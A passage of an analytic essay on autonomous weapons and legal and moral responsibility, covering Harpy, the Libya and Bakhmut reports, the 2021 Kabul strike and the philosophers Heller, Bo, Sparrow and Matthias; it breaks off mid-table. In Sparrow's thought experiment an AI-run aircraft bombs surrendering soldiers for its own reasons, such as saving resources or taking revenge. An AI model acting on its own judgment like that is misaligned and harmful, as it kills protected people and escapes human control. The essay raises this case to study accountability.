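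Even within one station, the choice of aim point can determine who dies. A drone that hits a propane tank endangers people who might be spared if it hit an empty corner of the roof. Planners who leave that choice to software can estimate the incidental harm only if they know what it is likely to select, so they should plan for the deadliest aim point on its list. This is a good rule whether or not the definition covers the Molniya.

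### The OECD's classification

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it could. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* classes the strike as an "AI Incident", on the grounds that using an AI system led directly to injury and death and that the system's role was "pivotal".

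An AI system wrote that explanation, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The page also gets the event wrong. According to its summary, the drone independently "selected and struck" a petrol station, but in Kramer's account people selected the station and the drone hit a wall.

The classification still holds despite these mistakes, because it requires only that the use of an AI system led to harm. A drone whose software only matched terrain would also qualify if its use led to harm. The word "pivotal" is harder to defend, because a human pilot with an ordinary Molniya could have attacked the same station that morning, and Russia was hitting about three stations a day across Ukraine. The software probably explains why the drone exploded where it did, but people decided to attack a petrol station.

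## Weapons launched without a specific target: Harpy, Libya and Bakhmut

The operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly gave it a particular petrol station as its target. With some other weapons, people choose only a target category and an area to search. The official definitions of autonomous weapons cover these weapons too. One example, Israel's Harpy, is decades old and attacks radars. Reports from Libya and Ukraine describe similar weapons attacking people, but the evidence for those reports is much weaker.

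### How Harpy finds a radar

Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it in the 1980s to destroy air defences. The company's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous", and the sales page of its American partner, Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, adds that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. Sari describes an attack in roughly these steps:

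1. Before launch, operators program an area to search. The weapon carries a library of the signals that known hostile radars emit.
2. Harpy flies to the area and circles, while its sensor scans for radar emissions.
3. Its computer compares each signal with the library.
4. If a signal matches, Harpy dives on the source and explodes. Nobody has to approve the attack.
5. If the radar stops emitting before impact, Harpy breaks off.

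Harpy circles because air-defence crews often switch their radars off to hide them. Published figures for how long it can search vary from two and a half to nine hours.

Sari also divides target verification between people and the machine. Before launch, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, which signals count as hostile, and how certain a match must be. The machine then determines whether a particular emitter is one of those radars. Sari considers the machine's share modest, because Harpy recognises its target by the same feature that defines the target category. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Rešlová, reproduces an article from The Verge in which Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, makes a similar point by saying that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in their backpack.

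This is a good reason to expect few false matches, but people near a real radar are still in danger. A radar parked beside a school emits the same signal as one on an empty hill, so Harpy's sensor cannot distinguish between them.

Newer weapons search for more than radars. The brochure for a smaller model, IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), advertises a camera as well as a radar seeker, and "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving targets "of all types". A parked lorry emits no radar signal, so software has to recognise it by its appearance. Sari discusses this problem using the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like. The learned features are only proxies for the ones that make an object a lawful target. For example, a rocket launcher and a crane lorry may both have a long flat bed with something raised at an angle above it.

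### What the UN panel reported from Libya

In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Turkey supplied the government with advanced weapons. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) says that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. Operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link, which the panel called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

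The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Its maker, STM, advertises machine-learning software for attacking vehicles and people.

The panel did not establish that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time, though several publications took its report as evidence that they had. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys, and the sentence about programming doesn't show that any particular attack took place without a link. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The Verge quoted the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result, but in the extract that Rešlová prints, the phrase seems to refer to their anti-aircraft missile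 systems.

Kallenborn thought the passage "heavily implies" that machine-learning software had picked targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously but that we don't necessarily know whether it did. He added that missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to one weapon. McDonald's reading is safer. Kallenborn also noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not someone is piloting it, so witnesses could not have settled the question.

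### The test near Bakhmut

In the Ukrainian case, a named source says the drones were meant to kill without supervision. In June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), the military launched ten quadcopters that flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes. The drones then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area for targets.

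The drones sent back no video. Ukrainian forces later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). dev.ua gives the toll as several soldiers, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz as at least two. All three accounts come from Kokhanovskyy's interview, so they are not independent counts.

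None of them explains how the software recognised a soldier. Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed". If he meant this literally, the drones had to detect people and vehicles but did not have to tell soldiers from civilians, and the only protection for civilians was the choice of area. That might have been enough on a stretch of front line where only soldiers remained. But the law of war also forbids attacking soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the choice of area would not have protected them.

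Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The government officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of attacks on people, and Kokhanovskyy said that such restrictions had stopped the project from going further. Other officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. A drone maker therefore had a commercial reason to say the technology works. However, it would be awkward to invent a test that the government would rather not discuss at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy.

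The test probably took place, but whether it killed anyone is less certain. Finding bodies afterwards does not show how the people died, especially in a place as heavily fought over as Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a link to an operator may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny.

### From one warehouse to a whole town

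The hypothetical drone can be turned into a weapon of this kind by changing one feature at a time.

In the original case, people have chosen one warehouse, studied it and estimated who might be near it, and the drone only has to get there.

Now suppose they have studied three rocket warehouses and let the drone pick whichever has the most lorries outside. The drone now chooses between targets, but people have checked every one. They have lost only the knowledge of which neighbourhood the blast will hit, so they must be willing to accept the expected harm at all three.

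In the next version of the case, the planners give the drone a category of target instead of the warehouses. The enemy has moved its rockets onto mobile launchers somewhere in open country that civilians have left. The planners know that such launchers are lawful targets, and they have good reason to think that hardly anyone else is there. They have not seen the particular vehicle the drone will hit, so the software has to determine whether it is a launcher.

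In the final case, the planners send the same drone, with the same software, to look for the same launchers in a town. Its task hasn't changed, but they know much less about what it will encounter. They can't estimate the incidental harm from striking a launcher that nobody has found yet, and the drone could mistake any of thousands of other vehicles for one.

| What people choose | What they know at launch | What they leave to the machine |
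|---|---|---|
| One warehouse | What it is and who is probably near it | Getting there |
| Three warehouses | The same, for all three | Choosing one of them |
| Launchers in empty country | That launchers are lawful targets and that few civilians are present | Finding a vehicle and judging whether it is a launcher |
| Launchers in a town | That launchers are lawful targets and that many civilians are present | The same, among thousands of civilian vehicles |

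The second row shows that letting a machine choose between targets need not add much danger if people have checked all of them. The danger grows when people stop checking individual objects, and grows further when they send the weapon somewhere crowded. The Red Cross similarly proposed limits on how long and how widely autonomous weapons may search, and suggested confining them to places without civilians, in an August 2021 statement to the Geneva experts that Rešlová reproduces.

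### The same recogniser in two places

An example with invented numbers shows how much the place matters. Suppose the drone's software wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles as a launcher. The drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour for one hour, and its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, so it searches 20 square kilometres. In open country with one civilian vehicle for every four square kilometres, it passes over 5 vehicles. In a town with 100 per square kilometre, it passes over 2,000.

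If *p* is the rate of false matches and *N* is the number of civilian vehicles, the expected number of false matches is *pN*. If false matches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| | Open country | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles passed | 5 | 2,000 |
| Expected false matches | 0.005 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | About 0.5% | About 86% |
| Chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle, with one launcher present | About 0.25% | About 57% |

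The last row takes into account that the drone can attack only once. It assumes that the drone dives on the first vehicle it flags, that it always recognises the real launcher, and that the launcher is equally likely to appear at any point in the search. Under these assumptions, the drone sent to the town is more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than the launcher. If the launcher left the day before, the drone has an 86 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle.

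Engineers would have to reduce the false-match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400,000 to make the town as safe as the open country. Planners could also shorten the search. Halving the search time would halve the expected number of false matches, but it would also make the drone less likely to find the launcher.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the software confuses launchers with one model of crane lorry, it may flag every lorry of that model, so the danger in a town with a building site could be far higher than the average error rate would imply. An error rate measured in open country may also be wrong for a town, where vehicles are partly hidden by walls and other vehicles.

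### Is a false match an execution error?

Suppose the drone dives on a bread van in the town and kills the driver. Arguably this is an execution error, because people told the drone to attack launchers and it attacked something else. They chose the right category of target, and nobody could have predicted that the software would mistake this van, seen from this angle, for a launcher. A soldier at a checkpoint who misjudges one car in a thousand will probably misjudge about two in 2,000, but each is still the soldier's mistake. All weapons sometimes fail, and if we counted every predictable failure rate as part of the decision to launch, hardly any failures would be execution errors.

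The argument for calling the death a foreseeable result of the launch is that the software may have worked as designed. Someone has to decide how high the recogniser's score must be before the drone attacks. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also mistakes more bread vans for launchers. Whoever accepted a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 and then sent the drone past 2,000 vehicles should have expected about two false matches. They could have worked out that a civilian would probably be attacked, even without knowing which one. Similarly, an army that knew its checkpoint soldiers made this many fatal mistakes would be expected to change how the checkpoint worked.

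The two test questions don't settle which of these views is right. A flawless performance would have spared the driver. Correct instructions might have done so too, depending on whether the search area counts as part of the instructions. It should, because people choose it before launch and the drone follows it. If it was unreasonable to send this software to the town, the driver's death involves both an execution error and a programming error.

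The second view is more useful for judging the people who launched the drone. In open country, they can fairly treat a false match as a rare malfunction, like the one that excuses the soldier in Heller's example. They can't do so in the town, where their position is closer to that of the planners who expected the caretaker's family to die, although those planners at least knew that the rockets were there. Whether foreseeing civilian deaths is enough for criminal liability is a separate question.

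Castellanos-Jankiewicz worries that jamming could let operators escape liability, because once a drone loses its link, only what people did before launch matters for liability, and they never saw the target. But operators choose the search area before launch, and in the example that choice changed the expected number of false matches by a factor of 400. This gives ample basis for holding them responsible, provided that investigators can find out where they sent the drone and what they knew about its software.

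They may have known very little about how often the software makes such errors. Kallenborn called their frequency in real use an open question in 2021, and no published account of the Bakhmut test gives a false-match rate. That is a poor excuse, since an army can estimate the rate by flying the same drone without a warhead over one of its own towns and counting the vehicles the software flags.

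## Kabul, 2021: the same question when humans controlled the drone

A false-match rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people make the same mistake. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians. People had selected the car, followed it for eight hours and watched it on video until they fired. The case shows that fatal mistakes can also happen when people select the target, and that those involved can face few consequences.

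### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

The United States was days from completing its withdrawal from Afghanistan. On 26 August a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul's airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, described what followed in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them conflicting. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners reportedly used, and as many as six drones were watching it when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m.

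The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. McKenzie's account and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* show that the people watching him misread almost everything he did.

| What they saw | What they took it for | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the suspect compound | The car in the threat reports | One of the commonest cars in Afghanistan |
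| Ahmadi taking a bag from another man | A match with how ISIS-K had attacked the airport | A laptop bag from his boss |
| Men loading containers into the boot | Explosives | Water for his home, where the supply was erratic |
| A man walking up to the parked car | An accomplice | His cousin, a former contractor for the US military |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Proof of explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind it |

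Bad luck played a part. At about the time the men in the car were unloading bags at the aid organisation's office, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. The team did not know the building was an aid office.

At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come to it all day. The crew fired because the car had stopped, and set the missile to explode inside it to limit the danger to others. It killed Ahmadi, his cousin Naser and eight young people. The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists three of the eight as Ahmadi's children, aged 20, 16 and 10, in *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*. The other five were between two and seven.

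The missile hit the car the crew aimed at, so a flawless flight on the same instructions would also have killed the civilians. Correct target data would have spared them. Under the two test questions, the error was therefore in the target data people gave the weapon, as in Belgrade and Minab.

### What the review found

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and had 29 people interviewed. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). By "execution errors" he evidently meant mistakes by staff, since nobody has reported that the drone or missile malfunctioned.

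Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. An observation supports a suspicion only to the extent that it is more likely if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analysts began with a 5 percent suspicion of the driver and then made four independent observations, such as the bag and the containers. If each observation were four times as likely for a bomber as for an innocent driver, the odds would rise from 1:19 to 256:19, and the suspicion to about 93 percent. But aid workers also carry bags and water. If each observation were only 1.2 times as likely for a bomber, the suspicion would rise to just 10 percent. By overrating each observation, the team could become nearly certain of something false even if they saw every event clearly.

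Watching for longer does not fix this, because it gives the team more events to overrate. McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, while Said thought eight hours was too short for careful analysis. Both can be right, because eight hours of following a car may not be enough to find out who is driving it. Said proposed red-teaming, which means assigning someone to argue against the team's interpretation.

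The team also failed to notice the children. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, according to CBS News. Said later told the New York Times that two children were visible nine seconds before the launch, according to Just Security. CIA analysts working elsewhere reportedly had signs of children too, but their warning did not arrive in time. Said thought the children were easy to miss, which is plausible for someone watching a car, but it is also a reason to have someone else watch only for children.

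### Who answered for it

Said found no violation of law and no individual conduct amounting to criminal negligence. He described an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), and left any discipline to commanders. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked McKenzie and another general for recommendations, and accepted their advice to change procedures and punish no one. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, told reporters on 13 December that the strike had not resulted from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

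McKenzie had said in September that he was "fully responsible" for the strike. Austin was therefore taking advice on accountability from the man who had accepted responsibility, which would be a poor arrangement even if the advice was sound. Outsiders can't judge the advice, because Said's full report is classified. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified.

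The military was also slow to admit what it knew. Within three hours, analysts believed the missile had killed three children, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous". The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023) reported that the family was waiting for a promised condolence payment in May 2023. In February 2024, officials would not say what had happened to the compensation, according to the Washington Examiner's *US gives no answer on relocations, compensation for drone strike victims’ family* (2024).

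In Kabul, people chose the target and watched it all day, and nobody received even a reprimand, so autonomy cannot be the only source of missing accountability. But it could still add to the problem. Investigators in Kabul had video and witnesses, and they knew who had done what. Officials could have disciplined people, as the CIA did after a similar breakdown over Belgrade, but decided not to. Those who fear a responsibility gap worry instead that with some weapons, even a determined investigator would find nobody it was fair to blame.

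### Heller's real soldier

The misreading of Ahmadi's day fits Heller's argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Critics say that machines should not kill because they lack moral judgement, an understanding of context, or compassion. Heller answers that these critics are comparing machines with an idealised soldier, who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on his decisions. Decades of psychological research show that real people fall well short of this, especially in danger. Heller argues that machines should be compared with real soldiers, and he thinks it is only a matter of time before machines follow the law of war better than people do.

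Heller also argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote and doesn't decide anything itself. He concludes that the decision to kill belongs to whoever chose what kinds of people and objects it would attack.

Heller's argument about accountability also starts from current practice. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank is not a war criminal if that belief is wrong. Some wrongful deaths therefore already go unpunished, and autonomous weapons are a special concern only if they increase the number. Heller expects them to reduce it by mistaking fewer civilians for targets.

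Kabul is strong evidence for what Heller says about people, but weaker evidence for what he predicts about machines. Suppose the team had sent an autonomous drone programmed to attack any white Corolla that visited the suspect compound and was later loaded with heavy containers. The drone would have killed the same family, even without fear or fatigue, because its programming would have included the team's false assumption.

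Heller could reply that people write such rules in safer conditions than combat, with time for testing and legal review. That is a fair point about a general library of radar signals, but it is less convincing for a rule written that morning about one car. The team that misread Ahmadi was in Qatar, far from danger, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, and it still fell into confirmation bias.

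The gap can be measured per strike or by the total number of wrongful strikes. Suppose people make 100 strikes and 10 of them wrongly kill civilians. A machine that halves the error rate looks like an improvement, but if cheap machines let the army make 400 strikes, 20 will wrongly kill civilians. That is twice as many wrongful strikes as before, and there may be nobody to answer for them.

### Bo's reply

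Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, answered Heller in 2025. Bo accepts that people are poor at choosing targets and that accountability for mistakes in war is already weak, but rejects two comparisons that Heller's argument depends on.

One is between humans and machines. Bo points out that armies usually combine soldiers with machines rather than simply replacing them. Programmers and the workers who label training data shape what the software recognises, and decision-support systems then shape what officers believe. In Bo's example, software may treat someone as a likely combatant partly because they regularly change phone numbers. That is a human assumption about suspicious behaviour, much like the one about the water containers, but software can apply it to thousands of people.

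Showing that machines make fewer targeting errors than humans requires error rates for both, and Bo notes that statistics on human errors are lacking. A machine's error rate comes from a sample of test data and may not hold in a new place. States also have not agreed on what rate would be tolerable. Many errors are not the responsibility of any one person. Bo cites the idea of a forced error, in which a person makes the mistake but earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. The Kabul crew's failure to hold fire comes close to this, since the people who had signs that children were present had no quick way to reach the crew.

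Bo concludes from this that the law should account for the whole system of people and machines, and should not treat today's gap as inevitable. More of the blame would fall on people who failed to supervise or intervene, and on those who ignored foreseeable risks. Bo also warns against blaming the wrong person. In some aviation cases, investigators and courts still treated the pilot as responsible after automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

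Heller and Bo agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both think an autonomous weapon acts on choices that humans made. Heller sees this as a reason to think someone has decided to kill, while Bo sees a reason to expect human biases in the machine. These conclusions are compatible, and together they place a good deal of responsibility on whoever writes the rules.

They still disagree about the baseline. Heller thinks a new weapon has to do no worse than soldiers do now. Bo thinks this turns a failure of the present law into a standard. Heller's comparison is the right one for an army choosing between two ways of attacking the same target tomorrow, though the army should compare whole teams, as Bo insists. The comparison doesn't help a government decide what to demand of either team. No one was punished for the Kabul strike, but that is no reason to accept the same outcome after an autonomous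 one.

### Blame for an honest mistake

Said called the Kabul strike an "honest mistake". In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, the philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale dispute that this removes blame. They base blame on disregard for civilians, which a person can show without intending harm, or even knowing of it, if more concern would have led that person to find out. Whether the strike team is to blame therefore depends on how hard they tried to check their belief, as well as on whether they held it sincerely.

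Talbert and Wolfendale then widen the question from individuals to the organisation. They use the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between a genuine accident, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and "systemic collateral damage", which keeps recurring because of how a military works. In a large hierarchy each person has only part of the information, so a commander may honestly and reasonably believe a strike is safe when someone else in the organisation has, or could easily get, information that would change the commander's mind. They argue that an organisation that leaves such faults in place year after year shows that it does not care enough about the people who die.

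They propose a Principle of the Moral Equality of Non-combatants to define "enough". Under this principle, civilians in Afghanistan have, other things being equal, as strong a claim not to be harmed as civilians in the United States. At a minimum, American planners should show foreign civilians as much care as they would demand from an enemy whose operations endangered Americans. Those planners would be very unlikely to accept a foreign drone strike in Ohio based on a common car, a bag and some water containers.

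The Pentagon can reply that other things were not equal. A bomb had just killed more than 100 civilians at the airport, most of them Afghans, and a real bomber, if not stopped, could have killed as many again. The team was weighing the lives of some Afghan civilians against those of others, so accepting a risk to people near the car need not have shown contempt for Afghans. This is a good defence of the crew, and perhaps of the officers who authorised the strike, but a weaker defence of the institution. The pressure of one afternoon doesn't explain why, after twenty years of American presence in Kabul, the team could not recognise the office of an American aid group, or why the military had no established way to challenge a mistaken interpretation. The crew that attacked the hospital in Kunduz in 2015 had also lacked a list of places to avoid.

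They suggest that algorithms or targeting policies may have led the military to select Ahmadi despite his innocent appearance. This is doubtful, because McKenzie mentions no such software in his account and says that people chose the car because it visited the suspect compound. Their case for blame doesn't depend on this suggestion.

They acknowledge that it is less clear what blaming an institution means. They reject automatic liability for every disproportionate strike that kills civilians unintentionally, because it would punish people who were not at fault. They would rather the military take responsibility openly and change its procedures, and they welcome a 2022 Pentagon plan that included measures against confirmation bias. This approach could prevent deaths, but unless someone outside the military checks the changes, it also lets the military decide when it has done enough.

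### When nobody watches the last approach

In the hypothetical, the crew learns nothing about the warehouse during the ninety minutes between launch and impact. In Kabul, useful information was on the screen up to nine seconds before the launch. The crew missed it, but a better-organised team might not have. An observer is almost the only protection for the bus passengers who shelter against the warehouse wall. An observer might also notice an apartment block or a farmhouse where the warehouse should be, and could call off the attack if the drone had a radio link. The benefit is less certain in the stale-data variant, because someone who expects to see rockets may mistake the families in the warehouse for the people guarding them, as the Kabul team mistook a cousin for an accomplice. An observer would make no difference if the planners had expected the deaths and accepted them.

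An unwatched flight also leaves less evidence, as with the drones near Bakhmut. After the Kabul strike, the team reviewed its footage as soon as it heard reports of civilian deaths, and it saw figures moving in the compound. McKenzie ordered an investigation within a day. Without footage, the army would have to send another aircraft or rely on people at the scene.

The people who chose the warehouse, checked the file and approved the attack are just as responsible for those decisions whether or not anyone watches the drone arrive. Someone can also be held responsible for the decision to send it unwatched. On Talbert and Wolfendale's principle, a commander should ask whether the army would tolerate an enemy sending an unwatched drone over one of its own towns. If jamming makes a video link impossible, the planners can still inspect the warehouse just before launch, or launch from closer so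 that the drone is out of sight for ten minutes instead of ninety.

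## Robert Sparrow's argument that no one can fairly be held responsible

The Pentagon could have punished people for the Kabul strike but chose not to. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that some weapons would create a true responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible. His argument doesn't apply to the drone in the hypothetical, as he more or less accepts, although it comes close to applying if the drone's onboard system misidentifies the target.

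### An atrocity with no error in it

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the machine's orders. In his scenario, the machine knew the situation and had reasons for the attack. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or acted in revenge for destroyed robots. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try.

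1. An army may use a weapon only if it is possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to blame the programmers for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander who sent it.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. There is nobody else to blame.
6. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the requirement that someone be responsible on respect for the enemy. He thinks that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The requirement also has a practical purpose, because nobody can enforce the rules of war without identifying who broke them. Sparrow allows for accidents, which happen in every war, but he objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

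Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. First, if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. Second, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

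Armies usually prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders guns to fire, knowing that shells can land off target, is responsible for the people they hit. Sparrow thinks this may be fair if the weapon is only unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon's autonomy grows.

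Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind we would regret inflicting on an innocent machine. Any machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can make decisions that no adult controls, but isn't mature enough to be responsible for them. He expects robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

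Sparrow gives the least attention to the claim that there is nobody else to blame, because he considers only individuals and the machine. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that states and other formal organisations can also have duties and deserve blame. On that view, the army that fielded the robot is an obvious candidate for blame. Sparrow could reply that an army, like a machine, cannot suffer. But then only an army's members, and never the army itself, could be to blame for an atrocity, which is hard to accept.

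### Matthias and the machine that learns

Andreas Matthias had coined the term "responsibility gap" three years earlier, for machines in general. *The responsibility gap* starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the user by providing an operating manual. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

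Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns by storing pictures of the ground it crosses and how difficult each stretch was. If this vehicle falls into a hole, no bad command from the operator caused the fall. The programmer can say the learning method was sound and the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars.

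Matthias describes programmers losing control by degrees:

- In a conventional program, people write every instruction. Any error is theirs, and they can find and fix it.
- A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Engineers can only test it from outside.
- A system that goes on learning by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes in order to improve, and it may change after any test.

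Matthias's argument assumes less than Sparrow's, because it needs only a machine whose behaviour people can no longer predict, not one that acts for reasons of its own. The difference matters because Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that Sparrow assumes weapons with general intelligence, which armies are not known to want. That claim about armies was easier to defend in 2021 than in 2026, when US planners were using a general-purpose language model to help find targets. Still, no such model controlled the weapon in any of the strikes described so far, and Matthias's argument would be relevant even if none ever did.

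Sparrow concludes that armies should not use the weapons. Matthias, however, thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so societies must find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

### The argument applied to the warehouse drone

Sparrow excuses programmers and commanders because the weapon makes its own choices, but the drone in the hypothetical doesn't make its own. People chose the warehouse, and unless something breaks, their instructions determine what the drone attacks. Sparrow accepts that "fire and forget" weapons, which are autonomous only in the sense that nobody controls them in flight, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Matthias's argument doesn't apply either if the drone runs a conventional program. Nobody can punish the drone, but that leaves no responsibility gap as long as there are people to hold responsible.

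In the wrong-entry and stale-data variants, people made the mistake before take-off. Responsibility is even clearer in the expected-deaths variant, because the planners themselves weighed lives against a military disadvantage, a judgment Sparrow's robot made alone. The navigation-failure variant resembles the stray artillery shell. If the army knew that jamming was likely and still sent the drone over farms, it accepted the risk. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, it was an accident of the kind Sparrow allows for.

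A late arrival is more like the accident on Mars, since the crew's information is out of date by the time the drone acts. But the technician could do nothing about the distance to Mars, whereas the army chose a drone with no radio link and a ninety-minute flight. Whoever made that choice can be held responsible for the risk to passers-by, even if they didn't know a bus would break down.

Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill. One could object that the drone is similar, since nobody decided to kill the bus passengers. But the planners of the strike, unlike people who lay mines, know both where and roughly when the warhead will explode, so they can estimate who will be there. An army that launched such drones without making this estimate would be much closer to one that lays mines.

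Responsibility is harder to assign when the drone itself misidentifies the target. Suppose engineers trained a neural network to recognise buildings from the air, and it gave the bakery a higher score than the warehouse. Nobody wrote a rule that favoured the bakery, and nobody can find one by inspecting the network's weights, so the engineers have lost some of the control that Matthias describes. But if they stopped the training before the drone entered service, their tests still apply to it. They could therefore have found out how often such errors happen, even if they cannot explain this one.

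In a further variant, the drones return from scouting flights and adjust their own recognition software using the pictures they took. By the thirtieth flight, the software relies on the colour of a roof and ignores its shape. Tests done before the first flight no longer show how it behaves, and Matthias's argument applies. But somebody still decided to let a weapon change without retesting it. Matthias defends machines that learn in use on the grounds that some tasks, such as running the lifts in a ninety-floor building, change too fast for fixed programs. An army might say the same of enemy camouflage, but that is a reason to retrain and retest the software often, not to skip the tests.

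Sparrow also notes that a fighter pilot may have to rely on software that labels other aircraft as friend or foe, and he asks whether we can hold the pilot responsible if the label is wrong. In the drone-strike hypothetical, the same question arises before launch for the officer who approves a target that a program proposed. But that officer, unlike the pilot, can usually check the target, so a responsibility gap is much less plausible in the officer's case.

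### Who answers for an accepted failure rate?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend some autonomous weapons by comparing them with bridges and medicines. An engineer has to build a bridge that withstands certain loads and weather. If it collapses in conditions it should have survived, the engineer, the inspector or a driver with an overweight lorry is to blame. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is, because building every bridge to survive such floods would take money that could do more good elsewhere.

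Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call the required standard of reliability the "tolerance level". Suppose the right tolerance level for a weapon is one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants. If it attacks three because engineers built it badly, they are to blame. Officials are to blame if they failed to regulate it, and commanders if they used it outside the conditions it was approved for. If it attacks only one, nobody is to blame for that death. Someone may still be responsible in a weaker sense, as a drug company may owe compensation for a known side effect even though it was right to sell the drug.

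So they accept that some deaths may look wrongful even though nobody deserves blame for them, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. They judge the weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, which they explain with an example about 20 million people, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
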